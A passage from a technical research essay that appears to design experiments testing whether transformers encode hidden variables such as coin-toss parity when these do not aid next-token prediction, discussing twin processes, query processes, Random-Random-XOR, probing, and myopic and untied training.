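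The latch is fairly easy to infer. If 80 per cent of tokens are *blank*, the last four tokens include a marker 59 per cent of the time, so someone who saw only those four, and guessed when all were *blank*, would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Even an attention head that weights all positions equally provides some information, because it supplies the excess of *up* over *down*. After n markers, the correlation between this excess and the latest marker is 1/√n, or ⅓ after nine (own calculation).

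*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) shows that a hidden variable can give misleading results when it is easy to read from the tokens. The experiment trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and six tokens, and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. It then sorted the activations into four clusters, counted the moves between clusters, and measured how far these frequencies diverged from the generator's true transition probabilities. With revealing tokens, the divergence was 0.114, compared with 0.379 when the cluster labels were shuffled. But an untrained transformer scored 0.120, so training had contributed almost nothing. Training made a visible difference only with moderately revealing tokens, where the trained networks scored 0.221 and the untrained ones 0.271. With uninformative tokens, neither did better than chance. The study is small, with five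 random seeds, and the comparison with untrained networks was added later.

Rarer markers make the latch harder to read off, but they also expose a weakness of attention. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied nearly the same variable. Their sequences contain instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit, or read back the last bit written. The latch is the same language without the read instructions. A single attention head can do the lookup, yet their transformers, including one with 19 million parameters, made sporadic errors when the sequences had unusually many or unusually few bits to ignore. A small recurrent network trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs. Imperfect decoding of a rare-marker latch could therefore result from attention errors rather than from the model not needing the variable.

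Parity, by contrast, is statistically independent of any proper subset of the tokens in a sequence of fair tosses, so with two or more tokens, no linear combination of them correlates with it. This protects against false positives from simple decoders. But a network also gains nothing from a partial solution, such as tracking the last five tosses out of ten, and gradient descent usually relies on partial solutions (own argument).

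Attention offers one route to parity. A head that weights all tokens equally computes the fraction of ones, which together with the position gives their number. A uniform head of this kind solves the Majority task of Rofin and colleagues, where later tokens repeat the most frequent earlier one. For parity, a later layer must then map even counts to one answer and odd counts to the other. With ten tosses it has to separate eleven counts, but with a hundred, neighbouring counts differ by only 0.01 in the head's average, so short sequences are much more promising.

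Token counts alone do not determine the permutation state. The number of *swap* tokens determines whether the arrangement is even or odd, but for long sequences the counts leave three arrangements about equally likely. A decoder given only the counts would be right about one-third of the time, compared with one-sixth for random guessing. Parity over about ten tosses seems the best compromise, with the permutation state as a harder follow-up (own assessment).

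### Useful in some sequences, idle in others

If a hidden variable is hard to learn, a model may never learn to represent it, so an experimenter can make the variable useful in part of the training data. For example, each sequence can start with the token *on* or *off*, with equal probability, followed by fair coin tosses. The generator tracks the parity of the ones, starting from Even. At each step, with a small probability c, it emits a report, *even* or *odd*, in place of a toss. The report is correct in *on* sequences and decided by a coin flip in *off* sequences.

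This generator has five hidden states: the start and the four combinations of mode and parity. Each face of the coin has probability (1 − c)/2 and affects the parity as before. A report leaves the state unchanged. In *on* mode, the correct report has probability c and the wrong one 0. In *off* mode, each report has probability c/2. R has five dimensions and H has rank 4. The one dimension of R∩N is the difference between Even and Odd in *off* mode, so "*off*, 0" and "*off*, 1" share a causal state, but "*on*, 0" and "*on*, 1" do not (own derivation).

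The network uses the same weights for every sequence, so if it learns to track parity in *on* sequences, it will also track parity in *off* sequences unless it learns to switch the computation off. Rofin and colleagues call the corresponding effect between positions circuit sharing. Switching the computation off would not reduce the loss, so we have good reason to expect the network to track parity in both modes. The *on* sequences also show whether the network can compute parity at all.

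A positive result from this design would show only that a network continues a computation where it has no use after learning it where it does, not that a network forms a variable that never helps. The mode token must come before the tosses. Otherwise, the network would process the tosses before receiving any information about whether a report would depend on them, and parity would be deferred rather than idle in every sequence.

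The permutation process can also combine hidden information that affects prediction with hidden information that doesn't. Suppose *swap* has probability ½ + ε when K is at the front and ½ − ε otherwise. The position of K now matters to prediction, and every token changes it in a way that doesn't depend on L or M. H has rank 3, so dim(R∩N) = 3. After either *swap* or *turn*, K is second, but the arrangements are LKM and MKL, which differ only in the order of L and M and therefore give the same predictions.

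Yet a transformer might have a reason to compute the order of L and M. If we number the positions 1, 2 and 3 and count modulo 3, so that 3 is the same as 0, *turn* adds 1 to K's position and *swap* changes its sign. The effect of each *turn* on the final position therefore depends on whether an even or odd number of *swap* tokens follow it. A network that works out K's position from all the tokens at once would naturally compute the parity of the number of *swap* tokens, and this parity, together with K's position, fixes the order of L and M. That order, if found in the network, would then be a by-product of a useful calculation (own derivation).

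### The twin process

If a network trained on the fair coin doesn't encode parity, this may be because it had no use for parity or because it could not have learned it anyway. To tell these apart, the experimenter trains an identical network on a twin process, in which parity affects the tosses slightly. The chance of a 1 is ½ + ε in Even and ½ − ε in Odd:

T^(0) = [½ − ε, 0], [0, ½ + ε]

T^(1) = [0, ½ + ε], [½ − ε, 0]

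The column T^(1)1 is now (½ + ε, ½ − ε), which is not a multiple of (1, 1) when ε ≠ 0. N is then {0}, the process has two causal states, and an optimal predictor must track parity and only parity.

The value of knowing it follows from the entropy of a biased coin, h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A predictor that ignores the history and always gives even odds has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats per token. One that knows the parity has a loss of h(½ + ε). The saving is

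ln 2 − h(½ + ε) = 2ε² + (4/3)ε⁴ + …

At ε = 0.05 this is 0.0050 nats, less than one per cent of the loss (own calculation).

A predictor that ignores parity can get hardly any of this saving. With ε = 0.05, 49.5 per cent of the tokens are ones in the long run. The chance of a 1 is exactly 50 per cent after a 1 and 49.0 per cent after a 0, so a predictor that used only the last token would save about 0.0001 nats, a fiftieth of the total. The first two tosses of each sequence are exceptions. Parity is always Even before the first toss and depends on only one token before the second, so a network can predict these tosses without any real tracking.

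The two processes differ in how often the parity is Odd, which affects the decoder's accuracy. In the twin, every toss leaves the parity Odd with probability ½ + ε, whatever happened before. A decoder that always predicted "Odd" would be right 55 per cent of the time in the twin and 50 per cent with the fair coin. Running both trained networks on the same fair-coin sequences removes this difference (own derivation).

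### Reducing the dose

The experimenter trains networks at several values of ε to vary how useful parity is, and records how well parity can be decoded at each value. The architecture, training budget and set of random seeds stay the same.

| ε | Saving from parity, nats per token | Tokens needed to detect the dependence, relative to ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0823 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0201 | 4 |
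| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.0008 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 400 |
| 0 | 0 | no number suffices |

The last column (own calculation) shows the difficulty with this design. Parity shifts the forecast by an average amount proportional to ε, while the randomness of each toss stays the same, so the number of tokens needed to detect the shift grows as 1/ε². Below some small ε, the network will fail to learn parity because the signal is too weak for its training budget. Decoding will then fail, and the curve will look the same as if networks discarded useless variables.

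*Transformers learn factored representations* gives a reason to expect this. It used a similar dial, mixing a generator made of independent parts with one whose parts interact, in proportions 1 − ε and ε. The networks first treated the parts as independent, although this made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and moved away from this only when the loss kept penalizing it. A network may likewise treat the twin as a fair coin for a long time before it learns parity.

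The experimenter therefore has to show at each ε that the network learned the twin, and ordinary standards for a well-trained network are too loose. X accepted networks whose loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum. At ε = 0.05, that tolerance is four times the reduction in loss from knowing parity, so a network that always predicted a probability of one half would pass. A better measure is the fraction of that reduction the network achieves. Because the true probabilities are known, the experimenter can compute the network's expected loss on each history directly, without the noise of sampled outcomes.

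This share can also overstate how good a network's forecasts are. If the forecasts move only half as far from ½ as they should, the network still captures about three quarters of the saving (own calculation). The experimenter should therefore also compare the forecasts in Even and Odd directly, at each position. If the network tracks parity through the sixth toss but not the tenth, the fair-coin network will probably encode it only through the sixth.

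Experimenters should also choose the number of training steps from the twin's results, before examining the fair-coin network, to avoid picking a favourable one. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues. The loss and the belief probe's error were still falling at the end. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe error began to rise after about 50 million. A decoding score from one arbitrary point in training may therefore depend more on when it was measured than on the process.

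A null result at ε = 0 is informative if the twin network achieved nearly all of the loss reduction available from tracking parity and the same kind of decoder found parity in it. Those results show that the architecture can compute parity within the training budget and that the decoder can detect it. If the twin failed to learn, the null result is not evidence about whether networks keep idle variables. If the twin learned but the decoder found no parity, the decoder is at fault, because the twin's predictions depended on parity.

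With the plain coin, one should also expect a null result. At ε = 0 the expected gradient never favours representing parity, so such a representation could come only from the initial weights, chance or a side effect of learning to output ½. The combined Mess3-and-coin process allows for more side effects, because the network has to build circuits that read each token and update a belief. Its twin is just as simple to construct, by applying the same ε to the toss in each pair (own assessment).

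## Building processes whose hidden structure matters only later

The twin process of the last section tests whether a network can learn parity when parity changes the forecast of the next toss. It does not test whether the network would keep information that makes no difference to the next token. If a network never keeps such information, then a null result on the fair coin reflects the architecture in general and is not evidence about idle variables in particular. A deferred distinction is the natural positive control because it is irrelevant to the next token but matters for later ones.

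In *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan (2024) interviewed two of the researchers behind the best-known experiment on such distinctions. Riechers gives the usual reason to expect networks to keep these distinctions: a model that merged them early would predict worse later.

### The Random-Random-XOR process

The process in that experiment emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and repeats. Its generator has five hidden states:

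- S comes before the first random bit.
- F₀ and F₁ come after the first bit and record its value.
- X₀ and X₁ come after the second bit. They emit 0 and 1 respectively, with certainty, and return to S.

From F₀, a 0 leads to X₀ and a 1 leads to X₁. From F₁ it is the other way round.

An observer who joins the sequence at a random time doesn't know where the triples begin. The observer's starting belief assigns probability 1/3 to S and 1/6 to each of the other states. Three alignments of the triples are possible. Each complete triple that obeys the rule doubles the weight of its alignment, and a triple that breaks the rule eliminates it. The observer can reach 36 different beliefs, all of which occur within the first six tokens (own calculation). Shai and colleagues also report 36. The observer is certain of the hidden state in five of these beliefs and still uncertain in the other 31.

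The next-token forecast depends on only a small part of the belief. The probability of a 0 is ½ plus half the difference between the beliefs in X₀ and X₁, because every other state emits either bit with equal probability. The 36 beliefs therefore give only 11 different forecasts, and ten of the beliefs give even odds (own calculation). The first two rows of this table show a deferred distinction.

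| Tokens seen | Belief | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is, chance that the one after is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | ⅓ on each of S, F₀, X₀ | ⅔ | ⅝ |
| 1, 1 | ⅓ on each of S, F₁, X₀ | ⅔ | ⅜ |
| 0, 0, 1 | ½ on each of F₁, X₁ | ¼ | 0 |

The process is also hard to predict from simple statistics. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) points out that no two of its tokens are correlated, at any distance. Its power spectrum is therefore flat, like that of white noise, and a casual observer would conclude that the sequence has no structure. A network must combine at least two earlier tokens to predict the next one with better than even odds.

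### What the layers contained

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and 64 numbers per position. Each training sequence filled a ten-token window and started from a hidden state drawn from the long-run distribution. They then collected the residual stream at every position for all possible inputs, and fitted a linear map with a constant term from these activations to the five numbers of the ideal belief.

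For Mess3, the same procedure had worked on the final layer. Here it failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but succeeded on the activations of all the layers joined into one long vector. The average of the points for each belief then fell close to the position the theory predicts.

They also tested whether next-token forecasts could account for the pattern. For each pair of beliefs, they compared the distance between the two representations with the distance between the true beliefs, and then with the distance between the two forecasts. The R² (the share of variance in one quantity that the other accounts for) was 0.95 for the beliefs and 0.31 for the forecasts. For Mess3, both comparisons showed a close match, as expected, because different Mess3 beliefs always give different forecasts.

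The contrast between 0.95 and 0.31 is a little less informative than it looks. The regression's target was the true beliefs, so any good fit will produce distances that match theirs. The 0.31 will then be close to the value the true beliefs would give, which isn't zero, because the forecast is a function of the belief. The main evidence is that the fit succeeded at all (own assessment).

Some of the fit could come simply from having many regressors. A ten-token window allows only 1,046 distinct histories of Random-Random-XOR, and the four joined layers supply 256 numbers for each. A regression of that size could explain up to about a quarter of the variance of a randomly chosen target (own calculation, counting each history once). The paper describes shuffling and cross-validation for Mess3, but not for Random-Random-XOR. It does report that the regression error for Random-Random-XOR fell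 as the validation loss approached its optimum, which an excess of regressors alone would not explain. The network therefore very probably encodes the beliefs, though a comparison with an untrained network on the joined layers would strengthen the case.

No single layer would suffice because the final layer has to supply only one number, the difference between the beliefs in X₀ and X₁, so the rest can disappear before the output. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves more generally that, for some processes, a perfect next-token predictor exists whose last vector does not contain enough information to predict the whole future. The same holds for a model trained to predict several tokens ahead. Probing only the last layer would have missed the deferred information in Random-Random-XOR, and could miss idle information in the same way.

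### Why this is not detachment

The R∩N test has already shown that the generator has no idle distinctions. We can see what this means by writing the beliefs as forecasts. Let P(00) be the probability that the next two tokens are both 0, and so on for longer strings. Then (own derivation)

b(S) = 8P(000) − 4P(00)

b(F₀) = 4P(00) − 8P(0000)

b(X₀) = 8P(0000) − 4P(000)

b(X₁) = 1 + b(X₀) − 2P(0)

and the belief in F₁ is the remainder. After "0, 0" the four probabilities are P(0) = ⅔, P(00) = 5/12, P(000) = ¼ and P(0000) = 1/6. The formulas return ⅓ for each of S, F₀ and X₀ and 0 for X₁, as in the table.

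A network that discarded everything useless for prediction would therefore pass the test just as well. The experiment shows that transformers keep information that is useful for later predictions, which makes it a suitable positive control.

### Solving the task without the geometry

A network can predict this process perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly. Shai and colleagues cite an example that Rick Goldstein submitted to a 2024 hackathon, a transformer whose weights he chose by hand. They conclude that the linearity in trained networks is an empirical finding about gradient descent and that optimal prediction doesn't require it.

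A transformer's first layer could check, at each position, whether the latest three tokens obey the XOR rule. Its second layer could count the violations separately for the three alignments, and later layers could combine these counts with the XOR of the last two tokens to produce the forecast. The counts and the position together determine which alignments remain possible and how probable each is, and the last token is still in the residual stream, so the residual-stream vectors determine the whole belief. But the belief in F₀ is the probability of one alignment multiplied by an indicator that the last token was 0, and a linear map cannot in general compute that product from its two factors. This example is my own construction and may differ from Goldstein's.

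If a linear probe fails to find a deferred variable that the network demonstrably uses, the network may represent that variable in a form the probe can't detect. The same probe's failure to find an idle variable would then be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

We know less about how trained transformers arrive at the beliefs for this process than for others. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that in simple settings transformers form intermediate representations with fractal structures related to the ideal beliefs but distinct from them. They explain these structures as the result of updating beliefs within the constraints of the architecture. Ideal updating takes tokens one at a time, but attention reads all the earlier tokens in parallel, so a natural approximation is to add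 up a separate contribution from each token.

Such a sum would be useless in Random-Random-XOR. If an observer sees one token and then misses the next, the belief returns to its starting value, whatever the first token was (own calculation). Each earlier token therefore contributes nothing on its own, and a network has to combine tokens before it can add anything up. An explanation that works for Mess3 will need a further step here.

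### Asking for the parity

For the parity coin, the most direct way to make the hidden bit deferred is to ask for it. At each step the generator emits the token *ask* with a small probability q and otherwise tosses the coin. After *ask* it always emits *even* or *odd*, which states the parity of the ones so far, and then the tosses resume with the parity unchanged. (The designs in this part and the parts below are own derivations.)

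The reports in the previous section came unannounced, so parity changed the next-token distribution at every step. Here parity has no effect on that distribution until *ask* has appeared. Algebraically, the difference between Even and Odd has no effect on the probability of any one-token word, but it changes the probability of the two-token word "*ask*, *even*". N is therefore {0}, and parity is deferred at every toss.

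The experimenter controls how remote the use of the hidden structure is by setting q, the probability of a query at each token. The chance of at least one query in n tokens is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Each reply the network predicts correctly lowers its loss by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats compared with a guess.

| q | Chance of a query within 10 tokens | Chance within 100 tokens | Long-run saving from parity, nats per token |
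| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | almost 1 | 0.0630 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.0069 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parity works best with short windows, for which q should be around 0.1. Variables such as the latch are practical over longer sequences, so q can be much smaller. At q = 0.01, the saving is slightly larger than in the twin process with ε = 0.05, so the two controls can be matched on the variable's total value to the network and still differ in when the variable is useful.

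This design has two practical advantages over the twin. First, the tosses stay exactly fair, so until a query appears, a sequence has the same distribution as one from the plain coin, and the experimenter can run the same test sequences through every network. Second, a network that has learned nothing is easy to recognise because it does no better than chance on the replies.

As with small ε, the experimenter has to check at each q that the network learned to reply correctly before interpreting any other results.

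### Carrying information or recomputing it

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes only a fixed-size state to the next step. Suppose such a network learns to reply correctly when trained on the query process. After any toss, its state is its only information about the past. If two histories with different parities led to the same state, the network would give the same reply to a query after either history, and one of those replies would be wrong. The state must therefore carry the parity after every toss, including the great majority that no query follows for a long time.

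Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026), in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, describe how any recurrent model that reads its input once has to compress each item before it is clear how the item will be used later. Its limited state therefore becomes a compromise between all the possible uses. When they let the model reread selected tokens, it needed a much smaller state to produce accurate results.

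At the position of *ask*, a transformer can compute the parity from the earlier tosses. Correct replies therefore require the parity only at the *ask* positions, and the vectors at the tosses could lack it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion for transformers in general. Because attention can look up past tokens as needed, next-token training does not pressure the network to summarise the past at every step. This makes it difficult to apply Riechers's argument from the interview to any single position of a transformer.

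Recomputing is limited by the network's depth, though. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers. If each state depends on the one before it, each must be computed in a higher layer than the last, and a long enough sequence runs out of layers. A network can avoid this when the whole chain of updates reduces to a simpler calculation that one layer can do in a single step. They count the belief-state experiments among the cases where depth-limited networks found such solutions for sequences of a fixed length. Parity reduces to a count of ones, but the permutation state is harder to simplify, so carrying a partial result forward may help more there.

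The same constraint limits when a carried result is useful. If a network computes the parity at some toss in its third layer, later positions can read it only from the fourth layer onwards. If the parity appears only in the last layer, no later position can use it, so storage for later use would not explain why it is there.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether transformers represent information before it is useful. In the Random-Random-XOR experiment, the deferred information is present at a position where it is not yet needed. By contrast, *The Belief State Transformer* used a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs and trained small decoders to predict the path's tokens from a single vector at the start of the path. In an ordinary forward-trained transformer, that vector contained incomplete information about the path. But ordinary transformers struggle with this task, so the information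 may be missing because the network never learned the solution.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, may explain part of the disagreement. They compressed blocks of activations into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes before an output shared with the codes of later tokens. When the task required a longer horizon, the activations retained information about tokens well beyond the next one, while in tasks with mostly local structure, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. Because the horizon depends on the task, one deferred process cannot be used to calibrate an experiment on another, so the control for the parity coin should be a parity process.

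In the query process, the experimenter should probe for parity at both the *ask* positions and the tosses. At the *ask* positions the next token depends on parity, so a network that replies correctly must represent it there, and a probe that cannot find it is inadequate. The control for the coin result is the comparison between the two networks at the tosses. If parity is decodable there in the query-trained network but not in the coin-trained network, its usefulness explains the difference. If it is decodable in neither, the query-trained network probably recomputes parity on demand, and the null result for the coin is no evidence against networks storing useless variables. Blocking attention to earlier tosses can then test whether the network uses them to compute its reply.

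A recurrent network trained on the same query data would help to interpret this, because it has to carry the parity. If a probe finds the parity at the recurrent network's tosses but not at the transformer's, the likely reason is that the transformer can reread the tosses. According to Shai and colleagues, another hackathon submission, by Keenan Pepper, already found belief geometry in recurrent networks on the processes from their experiments.

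The other is a transformer with the additional objective that Teoh and colleagues propose, which is to predict its own next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, the final-layer vector contains everything needed to predict the future. On Random-Random-XOR this should move the belief information into the last layer, where Shai and colleagues did not find it. But the vector could still contain idle information. If it also tracked the coin's parity, it would still satisfy the additional objective perfectly, because the old parity and the next toss determine the new parity (own derivation).

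### What lies beyond the training window

Whether a distinction is idle depends on the entire future, but the training loss covers only the tokens inside the window. Suppose the parity generator emits no queries until after token L, and each training sequence consists of its first L tokens. Parity is algebraically deferred, because a query eventually comes, but the training sequences are fair coin tosses, just as they are in the idle process. No network trained on them could therefore show which of the two processes generated its training data.

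This holds only if every training sequence starts where the process starts, because many windows cut at random from one long sequence would contain queries.

The algebraic test can account for the window by limiting word length. Let N_m be the set of vectors v for which vT^(w)1 = 0 for every word w of at most m tokens. As m grows, N_m shrinks or stays the same until it reaches N. After t tokens of a window of length L, only L − t tokens remain to be scored. If the difference between two beliefs lies in N_(L−t), distinguishing them does not affect the rest of the training loss, even if the distinction is deferred in the process as a whole (own derivation).

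Shai and colleagues' experiment already contains positions where some detail in the belief does not help with any forecast that training scores. If the last scored forecast comes after nine tokens, an observer can hold 17 different beliefs at that point, but these give only nine different forecasts of the next token (own calculation). Training scores no later tokens, so the further detail in the belief is useless there, although it was still useful a few positions earlier. The published regression pooled all positions. Fitting it separately to each one would show whether the detail disappears towards the end of the window, provided the analysis accounts for the different sets of beliefs at different positions.

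### Calling for a variable after a fixed delay

A process can also be built to exploit the end of the window. In one such process, each 12-token window contains one *mark* at a random position from 2 to 12. Exactly H tokens after the mark, the generator emits *even* or *odd*, the parity of the tosses before the mark. All other tokens are fair tosses. If fewer than H tokens follow the mark, the window ends before the parity is emitted.

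When H = 3, a mark at position 9 has its reply on token 12, the last in the sequence, so the parity at the mark is deferred. The reply to a mark at position 10 would fall on token 13, past the end of the sequence, so the parity there is idle as far as training is concerned. The model processes both positions with the same weights and has almost the same number of tosses to count, so they are more closely matched than positions from separate training runs could be.

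Later marks do follow more tosses, and parity gets harder to compute as the tosses accumulate. A gradual decline in decoding across positions would therefore be expected anyway. A second network with H = 6 helps to separate the two effects:

| Position of the mark | Reply inside the window, H = 3 | Reply inside the window, H = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 6 | yes | yes |
| 7 to 9 | yes | no |
| 10 to 12 | no | no |

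If usefulness determines what the network encodes, decoding accuracy should drop after position 9 in the first network and after position 6 in the second. If only the difficulty of parity matters, the two curves should have the same shape. A reply appears in eight elevenths of the first network's training sequences and five elevenths of the second's, so the second needs about 1.6 times as many sequences to train on the same number of replies.

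The mark also makes the network more likely to compute parity early. A head at the mark can attend only to the tosses before it, which are exactly the ones that count toward the parity. A head at the reply would have to exclude the tosses after the mark, so it is simpler to compute the parity at the mark and fetch it later. *Ask* comes immediately before its reply, so computing anything sooner has no advantage.

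Parity will probably remain decodable at positions 10 to 12, for the same reason as in the *off* sequences of the previous section, and a positive result would have the same limits. A sharp drop would be more surprising, because it would mean that the network had learned to use position to avoid a calculation that did not increase its loss. A null result for the plain coin would then be much easier to believe (own assessment).

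## Training the network and tracing why an unneeded variable appears

In the delayed-reply process, parity may be decodable at the late marks only because the network learned to compute it at earlier ones. An experimenter who finds an unneeded variable needs to know whether it arose this way or another. Rofin and colleagues trace its origin by splitting up the gradient, the vector of derivatives the optimiser uses to compute each change to the weights.

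### Three routes through the gradient

Let r be the residual-stream vector at position i after layer k, and let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Let L̃_j be the same loss with r held constant during differentiation. L_j and L̃_j have the same value, but the gradient of L̃_j leaves out every effect that the weights have on the loss by changing r. The total gradient is the sum of three components:

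- *Direct learning*, ∇L_i − ∇L̃_i, is the effect of r on the prediction of the immediate next token.
- *Pre-caching*, the sum of ∇L_j − ∇L̃_j over all j ≠ i, is the effect of r on the other predictions. Only later positions contribute, because r can reach another position's loss only if attention there reads from position i.
- *Circuit sharing*, the sum of ∇L̃_j over all j, contains everything that doesn't pass through r. It still affects r, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

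In the process with *ask* queries, direct learning doesn't train the network to compute parity at the tosses, but the other two components may. If a head at *ask* fetches the parity from the latest toss, training on the prediction at *ask* also trains the computation at that toss, which is pre-caching. If the network computes the parity at *ask*, the same weights may also compute it at the tosses, which is circuit sharing.

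Rofin and colleagues also estimate how much each component contributed to a particular feature. They train a network, fit a linear probe with direction w, and then repeat the training run from the same initial weights with the data in the same order. At each step of the second run they compute the mismatch

R = ½(w·r − w·r*)²

where r* is the vector in the finished network. The *influence* of a gradient component is its inner product with the gradient of R. A positive influence means that this part of the update moved the feature towards its final form. Summing over the whole run gives the component's integrated influence.

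If the probe can't decode parity, w is an arbitrary direction and its influences are meaningless, so the experimenter should confirm that the probe decodes parity before computing them (own assessment).

### Closing a route

The other approach is to retrain the network with one possible cause removed. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a language model's vectors at one position predict tokens several positions later. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes features for later use even though they are irrelevant now. The other is *breadcrumbs*, in which the features most useful now happen to be useful later as well. The paper introduces *myopic training*, which prevents pre-caching.

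In myopic training, the loss at each position doesn't send gradients to the vectors at earlier positions. Attention still reads from those positions, but the loss doesn't train the network to make their vectors easier to use later. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a network that is optimal for its present predictions given its own past computations. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which transformers don't have, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

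The synthetic task gives each position a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the correct output is x. When it is on, the output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) at a position doesn't help predict the output at that position, and for p = 0.01 there is a 90 per cent chance that no later position will use it. Two-layer transformers with ordinary training computed it anyway, in the first layer, and reached a loss (divided by p) of 0.096. Myopic networks reached only 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

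The sines that no later position used were still deferred rather than idle, because no one could tell from the history that the switch would stay off. But the result is encouraging for the query process, where parity also has only a small chance of being useful soon.

*Untied training* limits circuit sharing. Rofin and colleagues use one set of weights before a chosen position m and another after it. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, so pre-caching remains possible. Combining untied with myopic training prevents predictions after position m from influencing how the first set of weights is trained.

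Myopic networks often predict worse than ordinary ones. On short children's stories, Rofin and colleagues' myopic networks had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary networks, although probes for parts of speech did about equally well on both. Wu and colleagues found a much smaller difference for a GPT-2-sized model, and a larger one for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. If parity disappears under myopic training, the experimenter therefore has to check that the network still learned the rest of the process.

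### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Rofin and colleagues tested both ablations on two small tasks, with ten random seeds for each condition. In Majority, each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent in the first half. The feature of interest is the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the tokens that most often followed A, and the feature is whether the preceding token was A. Neither feature helps predict the random first half.

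| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half. Majority needs only one attention layer, so the network can solve it without preparing anything at earlier positions. Conditioned Majority needs two, because each position must record whether it follows an A before a later position can use that information. Myopic training doesn't reward making this record, and the networks trained that way failed at Conditioned Majority.

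In the first half, probes for both features did worst on networks that were both myopic and untied, and removing either restriction improved the results. Influence estimates for Majority showed that circuit sharing accounted for most of the feature in the first half, and that direct learning took over at the tenth token, where the network first needs it. For Conditioned Majority, the untied network learned the feature by pre-caching, while the ordinary network showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that circuit sharing led the ordinary network to a less robust shortcut.

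The second half depends on both features, so both are deferred. The experiment therefore supports the claim that deferred features need a route, but it doesn't include a feature that is useless throughout.

### OthelloGPT

The same is mostly true of their larger experiment, on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in random games of Othello. They counted a disc as useful for the next token if flipping its colour would change the set of legal moves. Probes decoded useful discs better than useless ones in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The 95 per cent intervals for integrated influence suggest why:

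| Component | Useful discs | Useless discs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning contributed to how the network learned the useful discs but had no detectable effect on the useless ones. The network learned the useless discs mainly through circuit sharing, with a smaller contribution from pre-caching. The estimates cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. They come from one training run, so the intervals can't reflect variation between runs.

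A disc that is useless now often matters a few moves later, which explains the positive pre-caching term. If a variable is idle in every game, this term should be zero, and the only remaining contribution should come from sharing with something useful.

Another experiment, on the pretrained language model Gemma 2, shows how easily an analysis can exclude detached features. Rofin and colleagues couldn't repeat the model's training, so they removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They first discarded features whose removal barely affected any prediction they measured, which left 14,565 of 16,384. Any detached features in the model are probably among the 1,819 discarded, though a feature may also have been discarded because the test texts were too short or the model has a backup copy of it (own assessment).

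### What each construction predicts

For the fair coin, none of the three routes rewards parity. Let p̂ be the network's predicted probability of a 1. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the log-odds of p̂ is p̂ − ½, whatever the history. Every path in the three components has this derivative as a factor, so each component is zero on average once the network predicts ½ after every history. Before that, the gradient pushes every prediction towards ½, which tends to remove any effect of parity on the output (own derivation).

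The same argument applies to unneeded variables in other processes. If a network's forecasts differ between histories with the same causal state, replacing them with their average never raises the expected loss, because the loss is a negative logarithm, which is convex.

An idle variable can appear as a by-product of useful computation. For example, the parity of the *swap* tokens might appear this way in the biased permutation process. The variable's influence by the direct or pre-caching route could then be positive, because the gradient reinforces whatever the network's own algorithm uses, which may include quantities that an ideal observer doesn't need.

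Each construction from the previous two sections makes a different prediction about where the variable should appear and which change to training should remove it (own derivations):

| Process | Where the variable lowers the loss | How it could reach other positions or sequences | Change that should remove it there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain coin | nowhere | no rewarded route | none |
| *On* and *off* sequences | *on* sequences | circuit sharing | separate weights for each mode |
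| Parity queries | at *ask* | pre-caching or circuit sharing | myopic training with separate weights for *ask* |
| Delayed reply, H = 3 | replies to marks at positions 2 to 9 | circuit sharing | separate weights after position 9 |
| Biased permutation, order of L and M | nowhere | by-product of K's position | setting the bias to zero |

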